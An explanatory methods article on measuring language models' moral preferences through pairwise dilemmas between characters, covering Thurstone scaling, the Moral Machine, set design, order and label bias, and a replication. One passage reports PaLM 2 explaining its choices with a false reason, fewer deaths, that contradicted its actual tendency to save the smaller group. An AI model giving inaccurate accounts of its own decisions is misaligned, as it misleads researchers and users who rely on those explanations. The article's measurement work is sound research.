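# Measuring a language model's moral preferences with pairwise dilemmas between characters

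## What the method measures and where it comes from

Researchers have been trying for some years to quantify how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions. One method comes from psychology. The researcher writes short descriptions of characters, which can be people, animals or groups of people. The researcher then shows the model two characters at a time and makes it choose one, for instance the one to save or the better person. From the choices over many pairs, the researcher computes a score for each character and ranks them.

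Suppose a building is on fire and a rescuer can save only one of two people, a nurse aged 60 or a shop owner aged 40. A researcher asks a model ten times whom the rescuer should save, naming the nurse first in five of them, and the model chooses the nurse eight times. Between the shop owner and a convicted burglar aged 30, the model chooses the shop owner, again eight times out of ten. This invented set has forty characters, which makes 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and, at ten choices each, 7,800 choices. The researcher first sets some pairs aside, including the nurse and the burglar, and then fits scores for the characters to the choices on all the other pairs. If the nurse scores above the shop owner and the shop owner above the burglar, the ranking predicts that the model will save the nurse rather than the burglar. The researcher checks this prediction against the model's actual choices on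 that pair, does the same for every other held-out pair, and counts how many predictions were right.

### Preference, ranking and score

The model saved the nurse (A) in eight of ten choices and the shop owner (B) in the other two. "The model prefers A to B" means that it picks A in more than half of its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Utility Engineering*, a study of 23 language models. They repeat each question, swap the order of the two options, and record a probability instead of a single verdict. The result for A and B alone would be weak evidence, because a fair coin comes up heads eight or more times in ten tosses about once in eighteen tries. The ranking draws on more choices, since each character is compared with up to 39 others.

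*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) takes from the theory of choice two conditions that preferences must meet to form a ranking. Completeness means that, given any two characters, the model either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If the model had saved the burglar over the nurse in most of its choices, its three preferences would have formed a cycle, and no ranking of the three characters could fit them all.

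A ranking gives only the order of the characters. Scores also show how far apart they are, based on how often the model picks each side. A character that wins 8 of 10 choices should be further above its rival than one that wins 6 of 10, and a formula such as the Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model converts these frequencies into gaps between scores. Predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding five to every score changes none of them, and researchers can put the zero wherever they like. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) sets the average score to zero. A negative score there means that an option is below average and does not imply that the model would choose to harm anyone.

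The direction of the scale also needs checking. Chawla and colleagues asked which person should be sacrificed and counted the person picked as the winner, so a high score in their results marks someone the model readily sacrifices. Reading the scores as a ranking of whom the model favours would reverse the order.

"Preference" here means a regularity in choices. Chawla and colleagues say that a model behaves *as if* preference orderings had produced its choices, and they claim nothing about the mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Choices alone cannot support that conclusion. A two-line program that always saves the younger person would make perfectly transitive choices among people of different ages, and its ranking would predict every held-out pair, but nobody would say it has values or cares about anyone. Mazeika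 and colleagues also looked for traces of the scores inside the networks, which is a different kind of evidence. Pairwise choices are not evidence about whether language models experience anything.

### Why make the model choose?

Pairwise choices can reveal that a model has no consistent order of preference, because forty scores may not be able to account for all 780 choices. For example, the model may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Asking it to mark each character out of ten would take only forty questions, but marks can always be put in order, perhaps with ties, so they can't reveal this inconsistency. With forty characters and ten possible marks, at least four characters must share a mark. Pairwise choices also need no scale, while marks are comparable only if the model uses the scale in the same way from one question to the next.

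Under forced choice, a model with no preference must still name one of the characters, so its indifference can show up only as a split near five to five across its answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the form of the question changes the result, also allows the answers "equal" and "depends". It leaves these answers out of the ranking and reports their share separately.

Asking the model for its principles would take even less effort, but its answer may not match its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a model states in answer to general questions from the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. It predicts that the two differ in models as they do in people, since models learn from text that people wrote. A model that says all lives are equal may still save the 40-year-old over the 60-year-old nine times in ten, and that choice is what affects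 people who rely on the model for a decision.

Economists call the preferences people declare "stated" and those inferred from behaviour "revealed", but the literature on language models uses the two words inconsistently. *Alignment Revisited* counts a choice in a concrete scenario as revealed, while Mazeika and colleagues call their own method stated, although it also consists of forced choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) counts a hypothetical choice as stated because the model faces no consequences from it. In that study, each of twenty models had to carry out the task it picked. This standard is sensible, and it makes every answer about the burning building a stated preference, since no rescue follows. Because usage varies, a paper with "revealed" in its abstract may contain only answers to hypothetical questions.

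### From crimes to driverless cars

The scaling method comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone. He observed that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He treated the impression each thing makes as fluctuating around a usual value. The closer two usual values are, the more often the person reverses their judgment, so the frequency of reversals measures the distance between them. This works even for things that have no physical measure, such as the quality of handwriting. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

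In 1927, Thurstone applied the method to moral judgments in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He paired nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 ways and asked 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if the two seemed equal. The resulting scale fitted their answers rather well. For example, it implied that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did, though the error reached 8 or 9 percentage points in a few comparisons. Although 56 per cent of the students thought homicide worse than rape, the scale ranked rape first and homicide second because it also reflected how each crime compared with the other seventeen offences.

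Thurstone checked his scale against the same proportions he had built it from, which makes any fit look better than it is, so later work tests its scales on held-out pairs. His law also describes one judge who answers many times, but he had 266 students who each answered once, a substitution he called a weak point. A language model suits the law better because a researcher can give it the same pair a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation with no memory of earlier answers. Thurstone cautioned that he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it and that their judgment might be quite wrong by some other standard, and the same caution applies to a model's judgments.

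The life-and-death dilemmas have a more recent source. In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened a website, the Moral Machine, where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma set one group of one to five characters against another, from a list of twenty types that included a girl, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Visitors answered in sessions of thirteen. The software varied nine factors:

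- species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status of the characters;
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally;
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

That gave about 26 million possible scenes, so almost no visitor would see the same one twice. The analysis therefore estimated how much each factor shifts the probability that people spare a character, averaged over everything else in the scene. The three largest preferences were for humans over pets, for more lives over fewer and for the young over the old. The age effect was 0.49, which means that when one side was young and the other old, people spared the young about three times in four. In a separate comparison of single characters with an ordinary adult, a girl scored 0.15 higher than the adult. Dogs, criminals and cats ranked lowest, with cats last.

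These results describe people who chose to visit a website, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat them as the final word on what societies want. Countries fell into three clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the one the study labels Eastern, which includes Japan and Indonesia. A majority preference also doesn't settle what a car ought to do. Rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017 would forbid any distinction by age, which contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the data.

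Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, was the first to run the experiment on language models. He generated 50,000 scenes with the original procedure, wrote them out as text and asked each model to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". He gave all the scenes to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2, but only 10,000 to GPT-4 because it cost more to run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a clear choice in about 95 per cent of the scenes, PaLM 2 in nearly all and the small Llama 2 in about 80 per cent. Takemoto dropped a larger version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no usable answers.

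Newer models have replaced all of these, but two of the results still matter to anyone running such a test. First, the models mostly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and many over few, but GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's on several factors. A model's preference can therefore have the same direction as people's but a quite different strength. Second, PaLM 2 had a slight tendency to save the smaller group, yet when Takemoto asked for reasons, its explanation was often that fewer people would die. That explanation was false, and a researcher relying only on the explanations would have recorded the opposite preference.

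Takemoto's result, like the main result on humans, was a set of nine attribute effects, with no score for each character. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) also measured attribute effects, but expanded the test to 19 models and 107 languages and presented every scene in both orders. Outside the work on dilemmas, Mazeika and colleagues applied Thurstone's scaling to models' choices among 500 described states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and tested how well the resulting scores matched those choices. Chawla and colleagues then applied the scaling to dilemmas, testing seven models on all 1,225 pairs of fifty Moral Machine characters.

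The full procedure, including the final test, is now routine enough to serve as a preliminary step. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, in which some of the options are groups of people or animals to save, held out 5 per cent of the pairs and fitted Thurstonian scores to choices from the rest. It required an accuracy of at least 0.85 on the held-out pairs before turning to its main question. All 28 combinations of model and subject area passed.

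Pairwise dilemmas don't have to involve death. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed ten recent models pairs of people, each described only by one or two things they had done, and asked which person was morally better. They converted the 29,134 choices into ratings using Elo, the system that ranks chess players.

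## Writing the characters and the dilemma

A ranking can only reflect differences that the researcher wrote into the options. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which uses Moral Machine-style scenes, represents each dilemma as V = (s, c¹, c²). The text s sets the scene, for example a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and c¹ and c² are the two choices of whom to save, for example a boy and an elderly man. A pairwise test usually keeps s the same and changes only the characters. The researcher therefore needs to write one scene that ends in a question and a set of characters to put into it.

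### Four kinds of character set

The quickest way to get a set of characters is to take a list of fixed types, such as a girl, an executive and a criminal. If the list comes from the Moral Machine, the researcher can compare the model with millions of people. Chawla and colleagues used the Moral Machine scenes that had one character on each side. They treated each combination of type and crossing signal as a separate character, so a man crossing legally and a man crossing against the light counted as two, which gave 60 characters in total. They then drew an arrow between the two characters in each human vote and kept the largest group in which a chain of arrows leads from any character to any other. Without such chains, the votes can't determine how far apart two characters are. The group had 54 characters, and they picked 50 of them at random. Since they used people's votes to filter the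 characters, a model's choices may not connect them equally well.

Comparing character types can show which types a model favors, but not which attributes explain the preference. "Executive" suggests an age, an income and a social standing. If the model saves a girl rather than an executive, that choice doesn't show whether age, wealth or something else made the difference.

A grid deals with this by spelling out the attributes and crossing them. Four ages, two sexes and five occupations give 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 characters, each of them a line such as "a woman of 60 who works as a nurse". Every occupation occurs equally often at every age, so the researcher can compare nurses with shop owners while age and sex average out. Survey researchers have a standard measure for such designs, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines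 this average marginal component effect (AMCE) as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. For a change in attribute j from level ℓ₀ to level ℓ,

AMCE = E[ Ȳ(ℓ, a₋ⱼ) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a₋ⱼ) ],

where a₋ⱼ stands for the profile's other attributes, Ȳ for the average rate at which people choose the profile, and E for an average over all the values that a₋ⱼ takes in the design.

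The measured effect of an attribute is an average over the characters' other attributes, and *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that it holds for a particular joint distribution of those attributes. Suppose that being 30 rather than 60 raises a nurse's chance of rescue by 10 percentage points and a burglar's by 40. In a set with equal numbers of nurses and burglars, the age effect is 25 points. If four characters in five are nurses, it drops to 16 points, although the model's preferences are the same. An age effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the list of characters is reported with it.

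Grids also grow quickly. Adding a past act with three versions to the grid above gives 120 characters and 7,140 pairs. Some combinations, such as an eight-year-old surgeon, make no sense, but leaving them out makes age and occupation correlated again. A grid also controls only what the text states. A model may associate "burglar" with poverty or a drug habit, so part of the apparent effect of burglary may come from those associations.

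Researchers can instead describe characters only by what they have done. Zhang and colleagues, whose study first circulated as *Every Act Has Its Price* (2026), assembled 229 acts, taking 149 from published research on moral judgment and adding 80 extreme cases of their own. They reworded every act to be gender-neutral. A language model then graded each act from −2 (extreme wrongdoing) to +2 (exceptional virtue), and three people graded all 229 without seeing the model's grades. The median human grade matched the model's for 207 acts and differed by more than one level for only one.

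Such a set can show how a model weighs conduct. But each act also involves a motive, a sacrifice and a victim, and these vary together. The study builds its two-act characters from one fixed act for each combination of moral area and grade, so a single story represents all exceptional loyalty, for example. If the model rates that story highly, the reason may be the loyalty or something else particular to the story. Using several acts for each combination would help separate these explanations.

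Finally, a language model can write free descriptions, such as one of a retired fisherman who is raising his granddaughter and owes money to half the village. These are closer to how people describe each other, and researchers can use them to test whether a ranking holds in natural, varied text. They don't isolate any attribute, because the fisherman differs from the next character in age, family, money and likeability, and probably in how warmly he is described. Researchers can label the attributes afterwards and estimate their effects, but the estimates will still reflect which attributes the writing model tends to combine. If it always makes nurses kind, for example, occupation and kindness will be correlated throughout the set.

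A grid is usually the best choice for a first measurement because it leaves the fewest attributes correlated. A small set of free descriptions can then show whether the grid's results also hold for them.

### Generating dilemmas by rule

Writing hundreds of items by hand is slow, and writers let details slip in. In procedural generation, a program assembles the items from fixed parts according to rules. Jin and colleagues built their multilingual trolley problems this way:

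1. They chose one of six dimensions: species, gender, fitness, social status, age, or the number of lives.
2. They took two contrasting groups on that dimension. For age, these were two of three groups (young, adult and elderly), picked at random.
3. They put between one and five characters on each side and held other features equal. Two girls might face two elderly women, so that gender and number are the same on both sides.
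4. They inserted both groups into one template about a self-driving car with failed brakes.
5. They presented the two groups as a list, once in each order.

The English version has 460 scenes averaging 47 words. With two orders and 107 languages, there are 460 × 2 × 107 = 98,440 items, which matches the total they report. They also built scenes from random characters of any type, with equal totals on both sides. These scenes come closest to a pairwise test of a mixed set.

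Even with these rules, a dimension can include factors that its name doesn't suggest. The lowest tier of social status includes both homeless people and criminals. A model that always saves the doctor may be reacting to poverty in one scene and to a criminal record in another, and the status figure combines the two. The dimension for number of lives includes scenes that pair a pregnant woman with a woman who isn't pregnant, where the choice also depends on whether a fetus counts as a life. For the species scenes, Jin and colleagues describe the numbers on each side as random and don't mention matching them. One woman may therefore face four dogs, and only an average over many scenes can separate a preference for humans from a preference for larger groups.

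Jin and colleagues point out that another advantage of generating items on demand is that the items were not online for models to learn from. This applies only to the exact sentences, because the characters and the runaway car come from an experiment that has been famous since 2018. A model may well recognise the situation and know how people tend to answer.

Rules can also control the structure of a story while a language model supplies the content. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) started from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. When a harm is a means, the arrows run from the action to the harm and from the harm to the good outcome. When it is a side effect, one arrow runs from the action to the good outcome and another from the action to the harm. The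 other two choices are whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent someone else's act.

The graph determines a template with empty slots for the agent, the action, the good outcome, the harm and other possible causes of the harm. The researchers had GPT-4 fill the slots, then combined the pieces into a story. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will improve the facilities but deprive residents of the park for a while. One version adds that the residents will keep their park if Noor does nothing, and another that the city has ordered construction anyway, so they will lose it whatever she does. Three features with two values each give eight versions of a scenario, so fifty scenarios give 400 items.

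GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both together, so Fränken and colleagues requested them separately and had a person supervise that step. Readers of their stories may also assume that if Noor does not renovate the park, another architect will, which blurs the difference between harms she can avoid and harms she can't. Fränken and colleagues suspect that loopholes like this are one reason their manipulations had rather weak effects on people's judgments.

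Fränken and colleagues also tested whether the harms and benefits were as strong as intended. Eighty people rated outcomes from ten of the scenarios on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. On average, they rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones, and very good outcomes 0.69 points better than mildly good ones. The outcomes GPT-4 wrote were therefore in the right order, but the gap between the two levels of harm was about twice the gap between the two levels of benefit. For the main experiment, the researchers used only the mild items, because earlier work had found that severe harm can mask the effects of everything else.

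These items ask whether one person's action is permissible rather than setting two characters against each other, but the same division of labour works for pairwise dilemmas too. A program can draw each character's age, occupation and past act from a grid, and a model can turn them into a natural sentence. A reader, or a second model, then tries to recover the attributes from the sentence alone. If the reader infers that a character is poor, but the grid has no attribute for wealth, the sentence needs rewriting.

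### When the tested model writes its own test

Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their stories, and the same version of GPT-4 was one of the two models they tested. Using one model for both is convenient, but it can distort the measured preferences. The model that writes the stories determines which differences between people appear. If the stories leave out caste or immigration status, the ranking can't show how the model treats them. The model may also describe the characters it favours more sympathetically, giving them a family and a reason for their mistakes. When it later picks those characters, the result partly reflects how it described them. Human writers slant their descriptions too, but their slant is less likely to match the preferences of the model under test.

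Fränken and colleagues did not measure how large this effect was, and they could hardly have done so with two models and one writer. In a fairer design, two models each write a set of dilemmas from the same grid, and both models answer both sets. If each model ranks the same underlying characters the same way in both sets, the writer matters little. If model A ranks young nurses first only in the set that A wrote, the writing is probably the cause. This design doubles the number of questions, and it will miss any slant the two models share. A shared slant is quite possible when the models learned from similar text.

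Human editing is the more common safeguard. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) surveyed models from 2023 using about 1,400 dilemmas between two actions. A language model drafted the dilemmas, and people then filtered, edited and annotated them. Half had an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and half were ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models gave the common-sense answer to the obvious ones, which served as a control. A model that fails them has probably not understood the task, so its answers to the ambiguous ones are little evidence of its moral preferences. Editors can remove errors and slanted wording from a draft, but they will find it harder to notice what the model left out.

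### Checking the set

Balance comes first, because no later analysis can repair it. Suppose a set contains doctors and clerks, every doctor is 30 and every clerk is 60. The doctors score 1.5 and the clerks −1.5. The gap of 3.0 fits a model that cares only about age just as well as one that cares only about occupation. Held-out pairs won't expose the problem, since they contain the same young doctors and old clerks, and the ranking will predict them very well under either explanation. The researcher needs the two missing kinds of character. With invented scores, the full set might look like this:

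| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Clerk | −1.1 | −1.5 |

The balanced set separates the effects of occupation and age. Doctors score 2.6 above clerks of the same age, while the young score only 0.4 above the old in the same occupation. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.6 means the model picks the doctor about 93 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.4 means it picks the younger person about 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who reported a strong preference for the young from the unbalanced set alone would have been badly wrong.

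Making a table like this for every pair of attributes, with the number of characters in each cell, takes minutes. Empty cells are the worst case, but nearly empty cells are also a problem. If nineteen of twenty doctors are young, the estimate for older doctors depends on a single character and whatever else is true of that character.

Severity needs the same treatment when characters are given past acts. If all the dishonest characters in a set are petty liars and all the violent ones are murderers, comparing dishonesty with violence mostly means comparing minor acts with grave ones. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sorted its scenarios into six blocks by severity, presented each block in two orders, making twelve sets, and checked every language model's choices against three formal models of transitive choice. No language model satisfied any of the three in all twelve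 sets, so how orderly a language model's choices look can depend on how serious the acts are.

Differences in length between descriptions can distort the results. In a sample question from *Every Act Has Its Price*, one side includes a 25-word description of a judge in a corrupt system who keeps ruling by the law despite death threats and the murder of colleagues. The other side includes "A person who enforced a rule", which is six words. Extreme acts need more explaining than ordinary ones, so in a set like this the more extreme character will tend to have the longer description. A preference for longer or more vivid text would then look like a preference for heroism. The researcher can count the words in every description and check whether length goes with any attribute. If it does, the short descriptions need more detail that doesn't make the acts more extreme. For example, the person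 who enforced a rule could be a steward at a village fair who asked a visitor not to smoke near the tents.

Duplicates matter more in sets built by rule or by a model than in sets written by hand. The 460 English scenes of Jin and colleagues together use only 61 different words, and a language model asked for a hundred characters will tend to repeat a few ideas. For example, "a surgeon aged 60" and "a sixty-year-old surgeon" are the same character. Leaving both in gives surgeons extra weight in every average, and makes the final test too easy if one wording is used in the fit and the other appears in a held-out pair. A search for shared words will catch most duplicates, and a person should read the rest. A few deliberate duplicates can be useful if the researcher keeps track of them. Their scores should be nearly equal, and any gap shows how much wording alone can change a score.

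The last check is for characters that win or lose every choice. If a character loses every choice, researchers can tell that it belongs at the bottom but not how far down. Some of the acts that Zhang and colleagues used won or lost every comparison, so the ratings may understate how extreme those acts are. The researchers repeated an analysis without the characters built from those acts, and its main result held.

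Newer models probably give unanimous answers more often. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models chose between following and breaking a rule. An older model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat often had a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 of breaking it, while the probabilities for GPT-5.1 and other recent models clustered near 0 and 1. If the same holds for choices between characters, a set of characters that produced finely graded answers two or three years ago may now produce unanimous ones, and the researcher will need characters who are more evenly matched.

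A pilot before the main run shows how common unanimous pairs are. The researcher picks, say, sixty pairs at random and asks the model about each one ten times. If the model chooses the same character all ten times in fifty of those pairs, most questions in the main run would have predictable answers. It makes sense to keep a few of these pairs to check that the model understands the dilemmas, and to replace or rewrite the rest. The final report should give the share of pairs that were unanimous, because a ranking predicts such pairs easily.

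### What the question asks

The same forty characters can produce different rankings under different questions. "Whom should the rescuer save?" allows for age, dependants and usefulness as well as moral merit, so a model may choose to save a child over a doctor without rating the child as morally better. "Who is morally better?" concerns conduct and motives. Age and occupation ought to matter little here, so a large effect of either is itself a finding. "Whom would you trust?" calls for a prediction of behaviour and should specify the task, since a reader might trust the convicted burglar to repair a lock and the nurse to look after a child. The name of each ranking should include the question used, because "the model values doctors more" is too vague a description of choices about whom to pull from a fire.

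The two versions of the study by Zhang and colleagues give different accounts of what the models were asked. In the prompts printed in *Every Act Has Its Price*, the models had to decide which of two people a self-driving car should save, while in the later version they had to decide which person was morally better. Yet both versions report the same number of choices from the same ten models, and several results agree to the second decimal. A new run with a different question would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so at least one version probably prints a question that the models did not answer. Anyone who publishes such a measurement should store the full prompt with each choice, because the exact question is easily lost.

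Small wording choices in the scene also matter. Jin and colleagues noticed that models reacted differently to "swerving" and "keeping going", regardless of who was in the car's path. They removed both phrases, listed the two groups, and ended with the words "it should save". This removed the difference between acting and not acting, whose effect could have been mistaken for a preference between characters in the original dilemma.

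A scene must also rule out any compromise between the two choices. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tested whether models favour their own side or other people, and its pilot included a third option, "Balanced". Every model chose it every time, so the pilot could not show which side they favoured. The study then switched to two options with concrete amounts, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. A fire scene has the same defect if the rescuer might go back for the second person, even if the answer format allows only two names.

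When a dilemma asks whom to sacrifice, as in the study by Chawla and colleagues, the winner is the character sacrificed, so a reader can easily interpret the ranking upside down. The study states the direction clearly, but somebody who reuses the data can easily miss the note, and software for fitting scores takes only winners and losers as input. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the mistake, because reversing the recorded winners also reverses the predictions, so the accuracy stays the same. The simplest protection is to record the spared character as the winner from the start. Another is to include a character whose place is beyond doubt, such as a remorseless murderer, and check its rank before reading the other results.

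Reversing the scores also assumes that the model never picks the same person to save and to sacrifice. The researcher can check this by asking the model both whom to save and whom to sacrifice for about thirty pairs. If it picks the executive for both, it is responding to something other than whom it would rather protect, perhaps the executive's place in the list or more striking description.

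## Choosing the pairs and asking the model

Asking about all 780 pairs of forty characters, five times in each order, takes 7,800 calls to the model, which one person can afford. Autenrieth (2026), an independent researcher, also made five calls in each order for *How AI Systems Think About Education*, which compared 144 short descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave. He put all 10,296 pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in December 2025, which took 102,960 calls. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so the 500 states of the world in the study by Mazeika and colleagues make 124,750 pairs, or about 1.25 million calls at ten per pair.

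### All pairs, random pairs or chosen pairs

With forty or fifty characters, it makes sense to ask about every pair. If there are forty, each character is compared with all 39 others, so none ranks higher just because it faced weaker opponents. The researcher can also check all 9,880 groups of three for cycles. With only 120 random pairs, about 35 of those groups would have answers for all three pairs.

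Choosing pairs at random is still the simplest way to save money. It gives a fair sample, so the share of unanimous pairs in the sample estimates the share in the whole set. But random pairs cover the characters unevenly. With 120 pairs, each of the forty characters has six opponents on average, but one may have two and another eleven. In about one draw out of twenty, at least one character has no opponents.

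Mazeika and colleagues select pairs adaptively, which means that earlier answers determine the next questions. Their procedure starts from a random regular graph. If each character is a dot and each pair to be asked about is a line between two dots, the graph is regular when every dot has the same number of lines, *d*. Forty characters with six lines each give 40 × 6 / 2 = 120 pairs. The procedure then runs as follows:

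1. Ask the model about the pairs in the graph and fit a score to each option.
2. For every pair not yet asked, compute the gap between the two scores, and add up how many comparisons its two options have had so far.
3. Keep the pairs that are among the lowest P per cent on the gap and also among the lowest Q per cent on the number of comparisons. If too few pairs pass, raise P and Q.
4. Draw a batch at random from the pairs that passed, and fill any remaining places with other unasked pairs.
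5. Ask about the batch, add the answers to the data, fit the scores again and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the first fit puts a nurse at 0.9, a teacher at 0.8 and a burglar at −2.0. The next batch is likely to pair the nurse with the teacher but not with the burglar, because the model will almost certainly save the nurse over the burglar. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one choice gives about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first character wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so one question about the even pair gives about as much information as five about the lopsided one. In the first round only closeness matters, since every character has had the same number of comparisons, six. Four rounds of 60 pairs would bring the total to 360 pairs and 3,600 calls, less than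 half of the full set.

Mazeika and colleagues say that this method works better than random sampling for the same number of questions, but the appendix they cite describes the steps without comparing the two methods. The claim is plausible, and anyone with a full set of answers for forty characters can test it by running both methods on them.

Adaptive selection picks unusually close pairs, so the model will look less decisive on them than it is on the whole set. The pairs left over are unusually easy, so a ranking tested on them will look more accurate than it is. The researcher should therefore draw the held-out pairs at random before the first round. Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that fills in answers for unasked pairs where the fitted model's prediction is confident, then fits the scores again. This step is safer to skip because it treats predictions as data.

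### Why the comparisons must connect

However the pairs are chosen, a chain of comparisons has to link every character to every other. Suppose a researcher compares twenty medical workers only with each other and twenty offenders only with each other. Adding five to every medical worker's score wouldn't change the prediction for any pair in the data, so the answers can't show how any medical worker ranks against any offender. The software may still produce a single ranking of all forty, because many fitting programs pull all scores towards zero when the data don't determine them, which makes the two groups overlap even though no answer supports it.

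A single pair across the groups connects them, but the distance between nurses and burglars then depends on ten answers about two people. It takes at least 39 pairs to connect forty characters, and many more to get a reliable result. A random regular graph with three or more lines per character is very likely to be connected, and a short program can check that it is.

Unanimous answers can make it impossible to estimate the distance between two groups, even when the researcher has asked about pairs across them. If the model chooses the medical worker over the offender every time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the two groups are infinitely far apart. For all the distances to be finite, every possible division of the characters into two groups must give each group at least one win over the other.

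### When the answer follows the position or the label

Position bias is a tendency to pick the first or second option regardless of its content. Label bias is a tendency to pick the option with a particular label, such as "A" or "Case 1". In the usual layout, the first option always has the label "A", so the researcher can't tell the two biases apart. Showing each pair in both orders offsets both biases.

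Take a nurse and a shop owner, with five questions in each order. Three models might answer like this:

| | Saves the nurse when she is first | Saves the nurse when she is second | Total for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Picks at random | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Always saves the nurse | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

If the researcher had always put the nurse first, the model that always answers "A" would have appeared to favor her as strongly as the model that always saves her. With both orders, the model that always answers "A" gets a gap of zero between the nurse and the shop owner, and so does a model that picks at random. Those two can be distinguished only by counting the answers separately for each order.

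Mazeika and colleagues think zero is the right result, because they interpret "always A" as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. They also found that, for many models, averaging the two orders in the data made the scores markedly better at predicting held-out answers. On pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

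This evidence shows that the bias decides the answer mainly when the options are close. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent between them, because a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. At $3,000 the model may slightly prefer the car, but too weakly to overcome the bias. The better predictions don't show indifference either, since removing any bias from the data should improve them.

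Averaging the two orders also doesn't fully correct the scores if the model has a constant push towards the first option. Suppose the log-odds of picking the first option equal the gap between the scores plus a push of 3, and the nurse's score is 1 above the shop owner's. Without the push, the model would save the nurse 73 per cent of the time. With it, the model saves her 98 per cent of the time when she is first and 12 per cent when she is second. The average is 55 per cent, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a gap of 0.2, a fifth of the true gap. Estimating the push along with the scores corrects this. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly adds a term to a Bradley–Terry fit for questions whose phrasing favours one side.

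Chawla and colleagues also randomly assign a label to each option, so that a preference for one label doesn't always help the same character, and they use four wordings of the question. Four wordings in two orders make eight versions of each pair, so their 1,225 pairs need at least 9,800 calls. Averaging over wordings removes the quirks of any one wording, provided they all mean the same thing. These precautions don't remove every inconsistency, since they still found significant intransitivity when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

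### The Saarland replication

Takemoto's Moral Machine test of language models shows how badly an unbalanced design can mislead. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) of Saarland University repeated the test on the small Llama 2 with the original program and settings, and got virtually identical results. They then gave the model the same 50,000 scenes in three altered forms. The first swapped the labels, so that "Case 2" came first, the second swapped the contents of the two options, and the third replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

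None of these changes affects who lives or dies, but they changed the answers drastically. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its measured preferences reversed. When the labels were swapped, it strongly favoured "Case 1" regardless of the content.

The reversal was odd, because a model that always picks "(B)" should show no preferences in a balanced test. Oh and Demberg counted how often the program had put each kind of character under each label. The larger group fell under Case 1 in 6,256 scenes and under Case 2 in 2,086. The old fell under Case 1 in 6,385 scenes and under Case 2 in 2,071. Species, status, fitness and gender had similar ratios of about three to one, and passengers and pedestrians never changed labels. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to have an age preference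 of about 0.5, as strong as the one Awad and colleagues measured in millions of people, though it may be in the opposite direction.

Oh and Demberg corrected the program so that each attribute was equally likely to appear under either label, and ran eight models on the new scenes. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, picked "Case 2" in 99 and 96 per cent of scenes and had almost no preference on many of the attributes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a large version of Llama 3.1 showed consistent preferences on several attributes, but these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. His figures for the strength of each model's preferences are therefore unreliable. The rerun did not include PaLM 2, which had seemed to save the smaller group while giving fewer deaths as the reason. A slight bias towards one label could have produced that contradiction.

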